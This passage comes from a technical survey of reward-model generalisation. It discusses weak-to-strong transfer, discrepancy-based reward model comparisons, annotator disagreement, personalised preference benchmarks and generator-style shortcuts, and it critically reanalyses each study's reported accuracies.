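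| Test set | Trained on the same data set | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 61.0% (HelpSteer3), 64.7% (UltraFeedback) |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 67.8% (Anthropic), 71.3% (UltraFeedback) |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | 71.5% (Anthropic), 73.5% (HelpSteer3) |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 64.9% (PKU), 70.2% (RAIL) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | 92.6% (Anthropic), 96.5% (RAIL) |
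| RAIL | 91.1% | 90.2% (Anthropic), 81.2% (PKU) |

The test sets differ in difficulty, so comparing one model's accuracy across them would be misleading. The model trained on Anthropic Harmless scores 72.5% on that data set and 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF because the PKU pairs are much easier. On the same test set, training on a different data set lowers accuracy by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness, counting both model families. The harmlessness figure is low partly because both families do better on PKU-SafeRLHF after training on another data set. PKU's own training pairs therefore seem to show differences in harmlessness less clearly than the others do.

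For the students trained on weak labels, Le and colleagues report gains over the teacher:

home gain = student on source − teacher on source

transfer gain = student on target − teacher on target

net transfer = transfer gain − max(0, teacher on source − student on source)

Net transfer penalizes a student that improves on other datasets but gets worse on the one it was trained on. For example, a Qwen student trained on UltraFeedback scored 0.41 points below its teacher on that dataset but 1.37 above it on Anthropic Helpful, so its net transfer was 0.96. These differences are easier to interpret than the field's usual measure, which divides the student's gain on its training dataset by the gap between the gold-trained model and the teacher. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, that gap is 0.08 points, so a gain of 0.82 becomes roughly 1,000%.

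Le and colleagues suspected that training on one source pulls the student's internal representations away from features that are useful in general. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model during training and adds a penalty:

loss = loss on the teacher's labels + λ · ( D(A) + D(B) )

D is the average squared difference between the last-layer activity of the student and that of the frozen copy, over the tokens of a response, and λ is 0.0001. The frozen copy isn't needed afterwards. The table gives accuracy on the target for five of the 24 combinations of model family, source and target.

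| Source → target | Teacher | Student | Anchored student | Trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 62.14% | 62.74% | 66.55% | 64.67% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 52.96% | 54.42% | 61.15% | 60.98% |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 64.26% | 68.85% | 66.34% | 67.76% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 67.42% | 67.59% | 72.11% | 71.88% |
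| Qwen, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 59.43% | 59.39% | 56.82% | 58.40% |

In the first row, anchoring raises the transfer gain from 0.60 to 4.41 points. In the last row, anchoring lowers the gain from −0.04 to −2.61, and changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applies to didn't fix this. Gold labels don't help there either, as the 8-billion-parameter model trained on them still does worse than the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher.

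According to the accuracies in the appendix, anchoring beat ordinary weak-to-strong training in 17 of the 24 combinations, with an average improvement of 0.9 points across all 24. Each accuracy on the helpfulness sets has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points, so many of the individual differences could be noise. Some of the benefit may come from just changing the model less. In the HelpSteer3 experiment with Llama, stopping training early raised the transfer gain on UltraFeedback from 4.80 to 6.26 points, while anchoring raised it to 7.93. On Anthropic Helpful, anchoring gained 8.19 points, well ahead of early stopping at 3.80.

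The weak labels also account for less of the problem than the study's framing suggests. On a new data set, an ordinary student scored on average 6.37 points lower than a large model trained on that data set's gold labels. A student trained on gold source labels still falls 5.22 points short, so only 1.15 points come from the teacher's mistakes. Anchoring reduces those 1.15 points to 0.23 but leaves the loss from changing data sets almost unchanged.

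### Testing where reward models disagree

All these tests use pairs chosen without regard to the reward models. Two good models will rank most such pairs the same way, and the pairs they agree on can't show which model is better. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead search for the pairs on which two models differ most.

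They took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, had a language model rewrite them into harder variants, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored everything. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers rescaled each one's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models A and B, they then picked the ten pairs of responses with the largest value of

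| [ s_A(x, y₁) − s_A(x, y₂) ] − [ s_B(x, y₁) − s_B(x, y₂) ] |

where s_A and s_B are the rescaled scores. One of the prompts asks what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave the shorter answer 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, while another model, ArmoRM, gave them 0.596 and 0.745. The score gaps are 0.588 and −0.149, so the discrepancy is 0.737.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the wins into a ranking. Ten reward models form 45 pairs, so this took 450 judgments, compared with the 10,000 needed to compare all the responses to each prompt. The table shows how often each model agreed with the judge on the pairs chosen for it.

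| Rank | Reward model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 65.3% |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 48.3% |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% |
| 8 | OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model | 36.7% |
| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% |
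| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% |

This ranking differs substantially from RewardBench 2's. Of the contrasts Luo and colleagues single out, the sharpest involves the last-place model, which does far better on that fixed benchmark. Here it ranks below the 2023 DeBERTa model, which is about a twentieth of its size.

The model that scores 24.9% may still be right on most pairs, because the test only uses pairs that two models rank in opposite ways. Exactly one of the two agrees with the judge on each such pair, so the average agreement should be about 50%, and in the table it is 49.9%. A model can also score lower on this test than a less accurate one. Suppose A is right on 85 of 100 pairs and B on 80, and they disagree on 15, where A is right on 10 and B on 5. If those 5 have the widest discrepancy, a test that uses only them will rank B first.

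The rescaling may also favour some models, because it depends on each model's highest and lowest scores, and a few extreme responses can shrink all the other gaps. When one model's gaps are generally wider, the search will mostly find that model's most extreme judgments, including its worst mistakes, while the other model need only slightly prefer the opposite response. In four of the five cases that Luo and colleagues print, the newer Skywork model has the wider gap and loses. Five hand-picked cases are too few to establish a bias, but repeating the ranking with scores rescaled by their typical spread would be an easy way to check.

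The judge's standard may also explain part of the result. Both lemming answers debunk the myth of mass suicide, and the judge chose the more detailed one. A reward model trained not to favor longer answers would disagree with the judge on that pair even if it assessed the content of both correctly. The judge's choices matched the majority of three language-processing researchers on 94.5% of 200 pairs. But the ten models were trained on other people's judgments, and the test changed the judge along with the prompts and responses.

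Luo and colleagues also gave a reward model extra training on 4,500 of the selected pairs, which raised its score on RewardBench 2 from 56.8% to 59.9%. They did not compare this with extra training on 4,500 random pairs, so the gain may come more from the additional labels than from how the pairs were chosen.

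## The same responses judged by different preferences

An experiment can keep the responses the same and change the standard used to judge them. This is the reverse of translating or paraphrasing a preference pair, which changes the text and is meant to keep the standard the same.

Suppose a prompt asks for a note declining an invitation, and one group of annotators always chooses the formal response A while another always chooses the casual response B. If 70% of the training labels come from the first group, Bradley-Terry training makes A's score higher than B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model is then right every time for the first group and wrong every time for the second. If each group supplies half the labels, the best-fitting scores are equal. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a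 similar example, in which the averaged score satisfies neither user. A bigger network wouldn't help, because its input is the same for both groups.

A reward model that scores each response the same way for two groups can match only one of them on any pair where they disagree. If the groups disagree on a share d of the pairs, the model's average accuracy across the two groups is at most 1 − d/2, or 90% when they disagree on 20% of pairs.

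The limit disappears if the input describes who is judging or what they want, because the reward model can then score the same response differently for each group. Formally, the preference shift becomes a prompt shift. Results therefore depend heavily on how much information about the preference the input contains.

### Disagreement that isn't error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two data sets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as diverging if the annotators chose different responses, unless all of them had only slight preferences or called it a tie. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

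The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes to each. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than random noise. The percentages are rough because the team inferred the causes of disagreement from small samples and agreed only moderately with each other about them. But errors would have to be several times more common to overturn the conclusion.

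Ideally, a reward model would give contested pairs a smaller score gap than pairs on which everyone agrees. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a random contested pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair. For the reward models that give a single score, the figure was between 40% and 49%, below the 50% expected by chance. These models included Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, both strong models of 2024.

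Part of the explanation could be that developers often train on the majority vote, which treats a three-to-one split the same as a unanimous choice. But training on every annotator's label separately didn't help, although it should have narrowed the gaps on contested pairs. Perhaps the features that divide people, such as length and formatting, also strongly affect the scores.

Reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response were somewhat better at detecting contested pairs. They treat a pair as contested when the two means are close relative to the spread. They ranked responses about as accurately as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and raised the detection figure to 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, which is still too low to identify individual contested pairs reliably.

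The same person may also judge differently at different times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. As an illustration, if 20% of labels came from annotators in this state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response, the overall preference would shift by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that the effect occurs in preference annotation, but they propose an audit to look for it.

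### When the prompt states the preference

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built pairs of responses in which the stated criterion alone determines which response is better. In one example, both responses argue that pineapple belongs on pizza. The first is better if the criterion is the use of nutritional and historical facts, and the second is better if the criterion is discussion of the economic impact.

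Without a criterion, every model necessarily scored close to 50%. When given a criterion, the existing models scored between 68% and 93%. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that the researchers fine-tuned on such pairs reached 98.5%, and people reached 97% on a sample of 100. So a reward model can learn to apply different criteria, at least when the criterion is explicit and the pairs are easy, as the researchers intended.

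The same models often failed when the instruction conflicted with ordinary standards of quality. Pitis and colleagues added a request for bad examples to real conversations and stated that poor responses should be rated higher. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, still agreed with the original human preferences 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the request. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but in later tests, reward models also adapted only partly to the prompt.

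*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also states the standard explicitly, with principles such as favouring clear language without jargon. However, ten language models wrote new responses for each principle, so the responses change along with the standard.

*RMGAP* keeps the responses fixed and varies the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that should make that response the best of the four. For a task about defining armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The prompts describe a need without directly naming the style. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

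The test includes 24 combinations of a model and a scoring method. Pairwise accuracy compares the right response with each of the other three. Best-of-4 accuracy requires the right response to score highest. Consistency is the share of prompts for which all three wordings produce exactly the same ranking of the four responses. The first row of the table follows from the design, and the other rows are results.

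| Reward model | Pairwise | Best-of-4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed score that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "yes" to "is this good?" | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
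| Qwen3-235B, rates each from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The best models reach a pairwise accuracy of 70%, only 20 points above a score that ignores the prompt. Each pair of responses is judged under two prompts, and the preferred response changes with the prompt. At 70% accuracy, the share of pairs a model judges correctly under both prompts is 40 points higher than the share it judges incorrectly under both. If it is never wrong under both, it chooses the same response under either prompt for 60% of pairs.

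In the first row, two implicit reward models kept the same ranking across wordings more than half the time, although their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%, so a consistent model isn't necessarily accurate. *RMGAP* counts a tie as an error, which probably explains why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 30.0% when it rated responses from 1 to 10. It would have scored higher with the usual half credit for ties.

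The leading Skywork model was least accurate on mathematics and code, at 65.9%, compared with 73.1% on chat. A derivation leaves less room for differences in style, so the right choice may be less clear. Some prompts may also have more than one suitable response. Two language models checked the data, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected a fifth of the tasks. Human accuracy on the same choices would show how much of the remaining 30% the reward models could get right.

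### Preferences of individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that the prompt leaves out. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, personal life and society, each from a different user. The source data lists about five things that each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers these points and one that avoids them.

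By default, the reward models receive only the question and the responses. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, with 72.4% on the arts, 75.9% on personal life and 75.5% on society. GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 71%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B between 67% and 72%. When Gemini 3 Flash also received the user's list, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the pairs are easy to judge for a model that has this information.

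The results are well above 50% because what one user wants is often what most people would want. If a worker's question calls for advice on talking to a supervisor, for instance, a generally helpful answer would include it anyway. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general. On questions about society, human raters gave them 4.30 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.97 for the chosen ones. Because the benchmark contains only one user for each pair, a fixed score for each response could in principle reach 100% accuracy, unlike in *RMGAP*.

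Ma and colleagues also tried giving the reward models the user's earlier questions. Adding the raw text lowered accuracy. Accuracy returned to its original level, and often exceeded it, when they trained another language model to predict the user's list from those questions and gave the reward models the prediction.

A reward model may use a person's history without learning what the person likes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that receive a user's earlier choices in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that history, 86% of the models' initially correct predictions stayed the same. Yet the histories had greatly raised accuracy in training, on one data set from 48% to 97%. The researchers suggest that the models may rely on shortcuts such as the questions a user has asked. Their alternative uses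 the choices to update a small set of weights for each user, and beat earlier methods by up to 5.85 points.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether their benchmark predicts the quality of a policy's responses. They tested six reward models, with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, as the policy. They used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses in one test and to train the policy with PPO in the other. A larger language model then scored the results from 0 to 1 against each user's list. The original policy averaged 0.136.

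| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2, 1 billion | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2, 3 billion | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation with benchmark accuracy is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two earlier sets of personalized preferences. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. The data don't support such a strong claim, because with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The confidence intervals that they report account for variation in the choice of test pairs, but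 not in the choice of reward models.

The smallest InternLM2 model also has a large effect on the correlations, which would be 0.70 and 0.90 without it. It is close to chance on the benchmark but second-best in both uses. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty to keep the policies close to the original model, and two of the policies ended with lower scores than that model had.

### What a low score means

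Pitis and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label the same test pairs five times, each time according to a different invented user profile. The table shows how often their fine-tuned reward model agreed with each set of labels, with and without the profile in its input.

| User profile | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 81.5% |
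| 4 | 37.0% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 53.0% | 67.2% |

The scores in the middle column come from the same reward model, prompts and responses. The model scores much worse than guessing on the third user's labels because its default preferences conflict with that user's. When the input includes the user's profile, the model matches the third user's labels about as well as the first user's. Profiles that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 of each user's choices gave most of the same benefit, with an average accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 80.3% for the true profiles.

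The fifth user's result is harder to interpret because accuracy stays at 67.2% even with the profile. The reward model may be applying the profile badly, or the profile may not determine which response is better. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-4 Turbo matched its own labels only 64.8% of the time when it scored the responses separately using the same profile.

A low score is therefore evidence of an inaccurate reward model only if the input contains enough information to identify the preference. The prompts in *RMGAP* are meant to provide that information, so most errors there are probably failures of the reward models. In the default version of *Personalized RewardBench*, an error may instead come from a reward model that accurately predicts what most people want.

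When the input doesn't specify whose preferences to apply, having the original annotators relabel the same responses can show whether a reward model disagrees with new users because their preferences differ from the annotators'. If the model agrees with the original annotators far more often than with the new users, it is a fairly accurate model of the annotators' preferences. Training on more of the annotators' comparisons would then do little to bring its scores closer to the new users' preferences, and could move them further away.

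## Responses from models the reward model has not seen

A reward model's accuracy can fall when a new language model writes the responses, even if the prompts and judges stay the same. One reason is that the reward model can learn to identify which generator is better instead of which response is better.

Suppose every training pair contains one response from a strong model and one from a weak model. The strong model's responses are one unit better on average, and quality varies within each model with a standard deviation of 0.5. The strong model's response is then better in about 92% of pairs. A reward model that can only tell the two models' styles apart, and always picks the strong model's response, will be about 92% accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. Its accuracy drops to 50% when a new model writes both responses.

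Real reward models also judge content, but they can use the many stylistic traces that generators leave. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four that reward models tend to favour: length in characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. If the stronger models in the training data write longer and more heavily formatted answers, the labels don't separate these traces from quality. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set for this shortcut, which uses existing human votes on unedited responses and covers cases where people's choices conflict with length or formatting.

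### Who writes the two responses

A test with a "new generator" can take three forms, and the same reward model can get very different accuracies in them.

| Who writes the responses | Effect of a learned liking for certain generators' style | Effect of pair difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One new model writes both | Small, because both responses share a style | Usually lowers accuracy, because the responses are close in quality |
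| Two new models write one each | Helps or harms, depending on which of them resembles the stronger training models | Depends on how unequal the two models are |
| A familiar model and a new model write one each | Can be large, and favours the same model every time | May even raise accuracy, if one model is much better |

A reward model whose score gaps have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 is right on 84% of pairs with a quality gap of 1. If one new model writes both responses and the gap shrinks to 0.5, accuracy falls to 69%, even if the reward model relies on no shortcut.

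In the next example, the gap is still 1, but the reward model adds 0.75 to the score of every response in a familiar style. When it compares responses from a familiar model and a new one, it is right on 96% of the pairs where the familiar model's response is better and on 60% of those where the new model's is better. If the new model's response is better in four pairs out of five, overall accuracy is 67%. Accuracy falls by almost the same amount as in the one-generator test, but here the cause is the bonus for familiar style.

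Pair difficulty alone could explain a fall in accuracy when one new model writes both responses, or when two evenly matched new models write one each. When a familiar model is paired with a new one, difficulty alone can't explain a large difference in accuracy between pairs where the familiar model's response is better and pairs where the new model's is better, provided the quality gaps are similar. Researchers who use such mixed pairs should therefore report the two accuracies separately.

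RM-Bench mostly uses a single generator, GPT-4o. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), which studies whether training on narrow data can make a reward model prefer bad responses in general, also uses a single generator, Claude Opus 4.8, for its 799 test pairs. This generator was chosen so that a reward model can't rely on the stylistic signature of the one used for its training data. The same paper warns against producing both responses in a pair with one request, because the generator may then deliberately contrast them and introduce cues that a reward model can exploit. Lin and colleagues used two new generators, but these are closely related versions of Llama 3 8B, since one is a further-trained copy of the other.

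### Seventeen known generators and four new ones

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of reward models on responses from unfamiliar models, in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They started from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 language models, ranging from Pythia-12B and Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. The gold model, a Llama 3 8B reward model called ArmoRM, labelled every response, so the standard of judgment stayed fixed.

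The researchers trained reward models on 51,200 prompts, using two of the four responses to each. They kept the other two responses for the test with known prompts and known generators. For the test with new prompts, they used all four responses to prompts they had set aside. For the last two tests, they had four new models (Gemma 2 2B, OLMo 2 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Mistral 7B) answer both sets of prompts. Every pair in these two tests therefore compares responses from two different new models.

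Hong and colleagues report ranking accuracy only for the test with known prompts and generators. For the other tests they use Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. Without ties, accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.705 corresponds to about 85.3%. The table shows their results for reward models trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, converted to accuracy.

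| Reward model | Both known | New prompts | New generators | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 0.3 points with new prompts, 5.3 with new generators and 5.6 with both. LeVine and colleagues found the same order when they translated prompts and responses. But the new prompts here are a random part of the same data set, so they resemble the training prompts, while the new generators come from different model families. The result shows that the reward models hadn't merely memorized their prompts, but it is only weak evidence of how accurate they would be on prompts of a different kind.

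Harder pairs could account for much of the 5.3-point fall. A pool that contains both Pythia-12B and GPT-4 will produce many pairs in which one response is clearly better, whereas the four new models are all small and probably closer in quality. A plausible reduction in the quality gaps would be enough to produce the whole fall, about 20% if all gaps were equal in size or about 30% if they were normally distributed around zero.

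Closer pairs don't fully explain the drop, because reward models lost different amounts of accuracy on identical pairs. With the ordinary loss, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell 6.1 points. With a loss that normalizes the scores, the same network's accuracy fell 9.3 points, from 81.8%. Closer pairs should have lowered both by similar amounts. The base model also seems to matter. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell 3.8 points and its Qwen counterpart fell 5.4, after starting almost level. The gold model is a Llama, so it may be easier for the Llama reward models to imitate on unfamiliar text.

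Hong and colleagues picked new families because so many of the 17 known generators descend from Llama 2. The four replacements are also small, and most are newer than the known generators, so the experiment can't separate the effect of family from the effects of size and release date. Separating them would require several models of different sizes and ages from each family.

The researchers conclude that preference data sets need responses from diverse language models. This is sensible advice, but they didn't vary the number of language models, and a pool of 17 still left a gap of several points.

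### Why the scores grow too extreme

Hong and colleagues trace the problem to how a reward model computes its score. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and the output layer multiplies it by a learned vector w:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) = ‖w‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos θ

where ‖h‖, the norm, is the length of the hidden state and θ is the angle between h and w. The Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero. For a correctly ranked pair, widening the score gap from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, although the ranking was right already. The network can widen the gap simply by making its hidden states longer.

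On unfamiliar text, the length of the hidden state may vary for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose the vector w has length 1, so the score is the hidden state's length times the cosine of its angle with w. If the better response has a cosine of 0.6 and a hidden state of length 10, it scores 6.0. If the worse response has a cosine of 0.5 and a hidden state of length 13, it scores higher, at 6.5.

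Hong and colleagues call this spread of norms the main source of the reward models' failure to generalize. This fits one of their results, in which a loss they expected to widen the spread lowered accuracy on new generators by another 1.5 points on average, and on known ones by 0.9. But the normalized loss, which is supposed to stop the norm from affecting the score, did worst. The researchers infer that the norm also carries useful information and should be gently controlled rather than removed. They may be right, but then the spread of norms explains the failure less neatly than they suggest.

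Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization adds a penalty that pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero. Scores of 9 and 8 imply the same preference as 0.5 and −0.5, but the first pair adds 17 to the batch's sum and the second adds nothing. Because the batches are random, the model can most reliably keep their sums near zero by centring every pair near zero. The penalty can therefore discourage large scores without narrowing the gaps needed to fit the labels.

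With new generators, average accuracy rose slightly, from 78.5% to 79.1%. It rose about as much on new prompts with known generators, so the method doesn't specifically help with unfamiliar styles. The average drop in accuracy from known to new generators shrank only from 5.3 points to 4.9.

The effect on style is clearer in a larger experiment, where the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Skywork's preference data and tested it on RM-Bench. In the hard comparisons, the incorrect response has the richer style. The first row is Skywork's own model, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

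| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy didn't change. By the same rough estimate as for the earlier RM-Bench results, the strongest penalty reduced the bonus for richer style by about 40% and the effect of correctness by about 7%. The reward model therefore relied less on style, the cue most likely to mislead it when the generator changes.

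Hong and colleagues then trained policies with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each sampled response with others to the same prompt. In the gold-model setting, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models. Both policies scored increasingly well on their own reward models, but the gold score stagnated in the last half of training with the ordinary reward model and kept rising with the regularized one.

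The researchers compared policies from the 8-billion-parameter reward models (λ = 0.001) on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges responses and a correction removes the advantage of length. The win rate was 8.41% with the ordinary reward model and 9.02% with the regularized one. The abstract describes this as a 7% increase, which is relative, and the difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance. The change in length is more convincing, as the regularized model's policy wrote responses 39% shorter. One would expect this from a reward model that favors elaborate answers less.

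### Fresh comparisons for each version of Llama 2

In practice, the new generator is often the policy itself after another round of training. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), who trained Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, warned in *Llama 2* that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't trained on samples from the newest version of the policy.

Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered comparisons of responses from the latest versions and retrained the reward models. It produced five successive versions of the model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to RLHF-V4, it fine-tuned the policy on the responses that the best available reward model scored highest, and after that it added PPO.

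Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The table shows the final helpfulness model's accuracy on all the held-out helpfulness comparisons and the final safety model's accuracy on all the held-out safety comparisons, grouped by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
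|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

These figures combine the batches, so they don't show how quickly an outdated reward model loses accuracy. A shift toward harder pairs could also be mistaken for such a loss. Based on these figures, if 20% of the helpfulness pairs moved from "significantly better" to "slightly better", accuracy would fall by 4 points with no change in the reward model. This could well happen during training, as both variants improve and their responses become harder to tell apart.

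The helpfulness model's results on other data support the same point. It agreed with the annotators on 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but on only 63.2% of Meta's, although Meta's pairs came from the models it was meant to judge. OpenAssistant's reward model also did much worse on Meta's pairs (53.8%) than on Anthropic's (67.7%), so Meta's comparisons are probably just harder, or their labels noisier.

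A better check is to score each weekly test set with both the previous reward model and the updated one, which keeps the difficulty of the pairs the same for both. The updated model also has more training data, so a fair test would train the previous model on an equal number of extra comparisons from older versions of the policy.

Touvron and colleagues trained the reward model on responses from their own models and on open preference data from other generators. They kept the open data because they saw no harm from it and thought it might stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

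### Responses from the same family

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it might prefer text that resembles the output of its own model family. Much of the evidence for such favouritism comes from language models prompted as judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that, after controlling for response quality, Claude and GPT judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both to write responses and to judge them. After accounting for differences in judges' strictness and generators' quality, it found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family.

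These results may not carry over to reward models, because preference training can weaken or replace the base model's preferences. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model keeps some of its base model's abilities. On mathematics, their reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 outperformed those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. This doesn't show that they favoured Qwen's responses. The benchmark mixes responses from 20 models, which makes any one generator's style a less useful cue. However, the paper reports scores by subject, not by whether the generator is new to the reward model.

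A base model's biases may also persist through reward model training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models on identical data, and found persistent differences in the values they favoured. The same differences appear in the probabilities that the base models assign to text. If these probabilities still influence a reward model's scores, it may score responses from models in its own family higher, since its base model is likely to assign them high probability too. This last inference is a conjecture, because the experiment measured values and did not test whether reward models favour responses from their own family.

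*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on family names. For each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, it compares the likelihood of a response under that model with a baseline across models, then correlates the difference with the reward. The baseline accounts for responses that are probable under every model, perhaps just because they are fluent or conventional, since high rewards for those may be justified. A remaining correlation suggests that the reward model is sensitive to one model's style. The paper adds that this sensitivity may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better PPO results when the reward model and the policy had the same lineage.

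A correlation can still mislead if one model's typical responses really are better. The safest check is to compare the reward model's accuracy on pairs where the related model's response is better with its accuracy on pairs where that response is worse by the same amount. A reward model that favours its own family will be more accurate on the first group.

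## Explicit, implicit and generative reward models under shift

Two reward models can start from the same language model, learn from the same preference pairs and still differ in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, because they compute their scores differently. An explicit reward model multiplies the hidden state h(x, y) by a learned vector w. An implicit one compares a response's probability after DPO training with its probability under the reference model:

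r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

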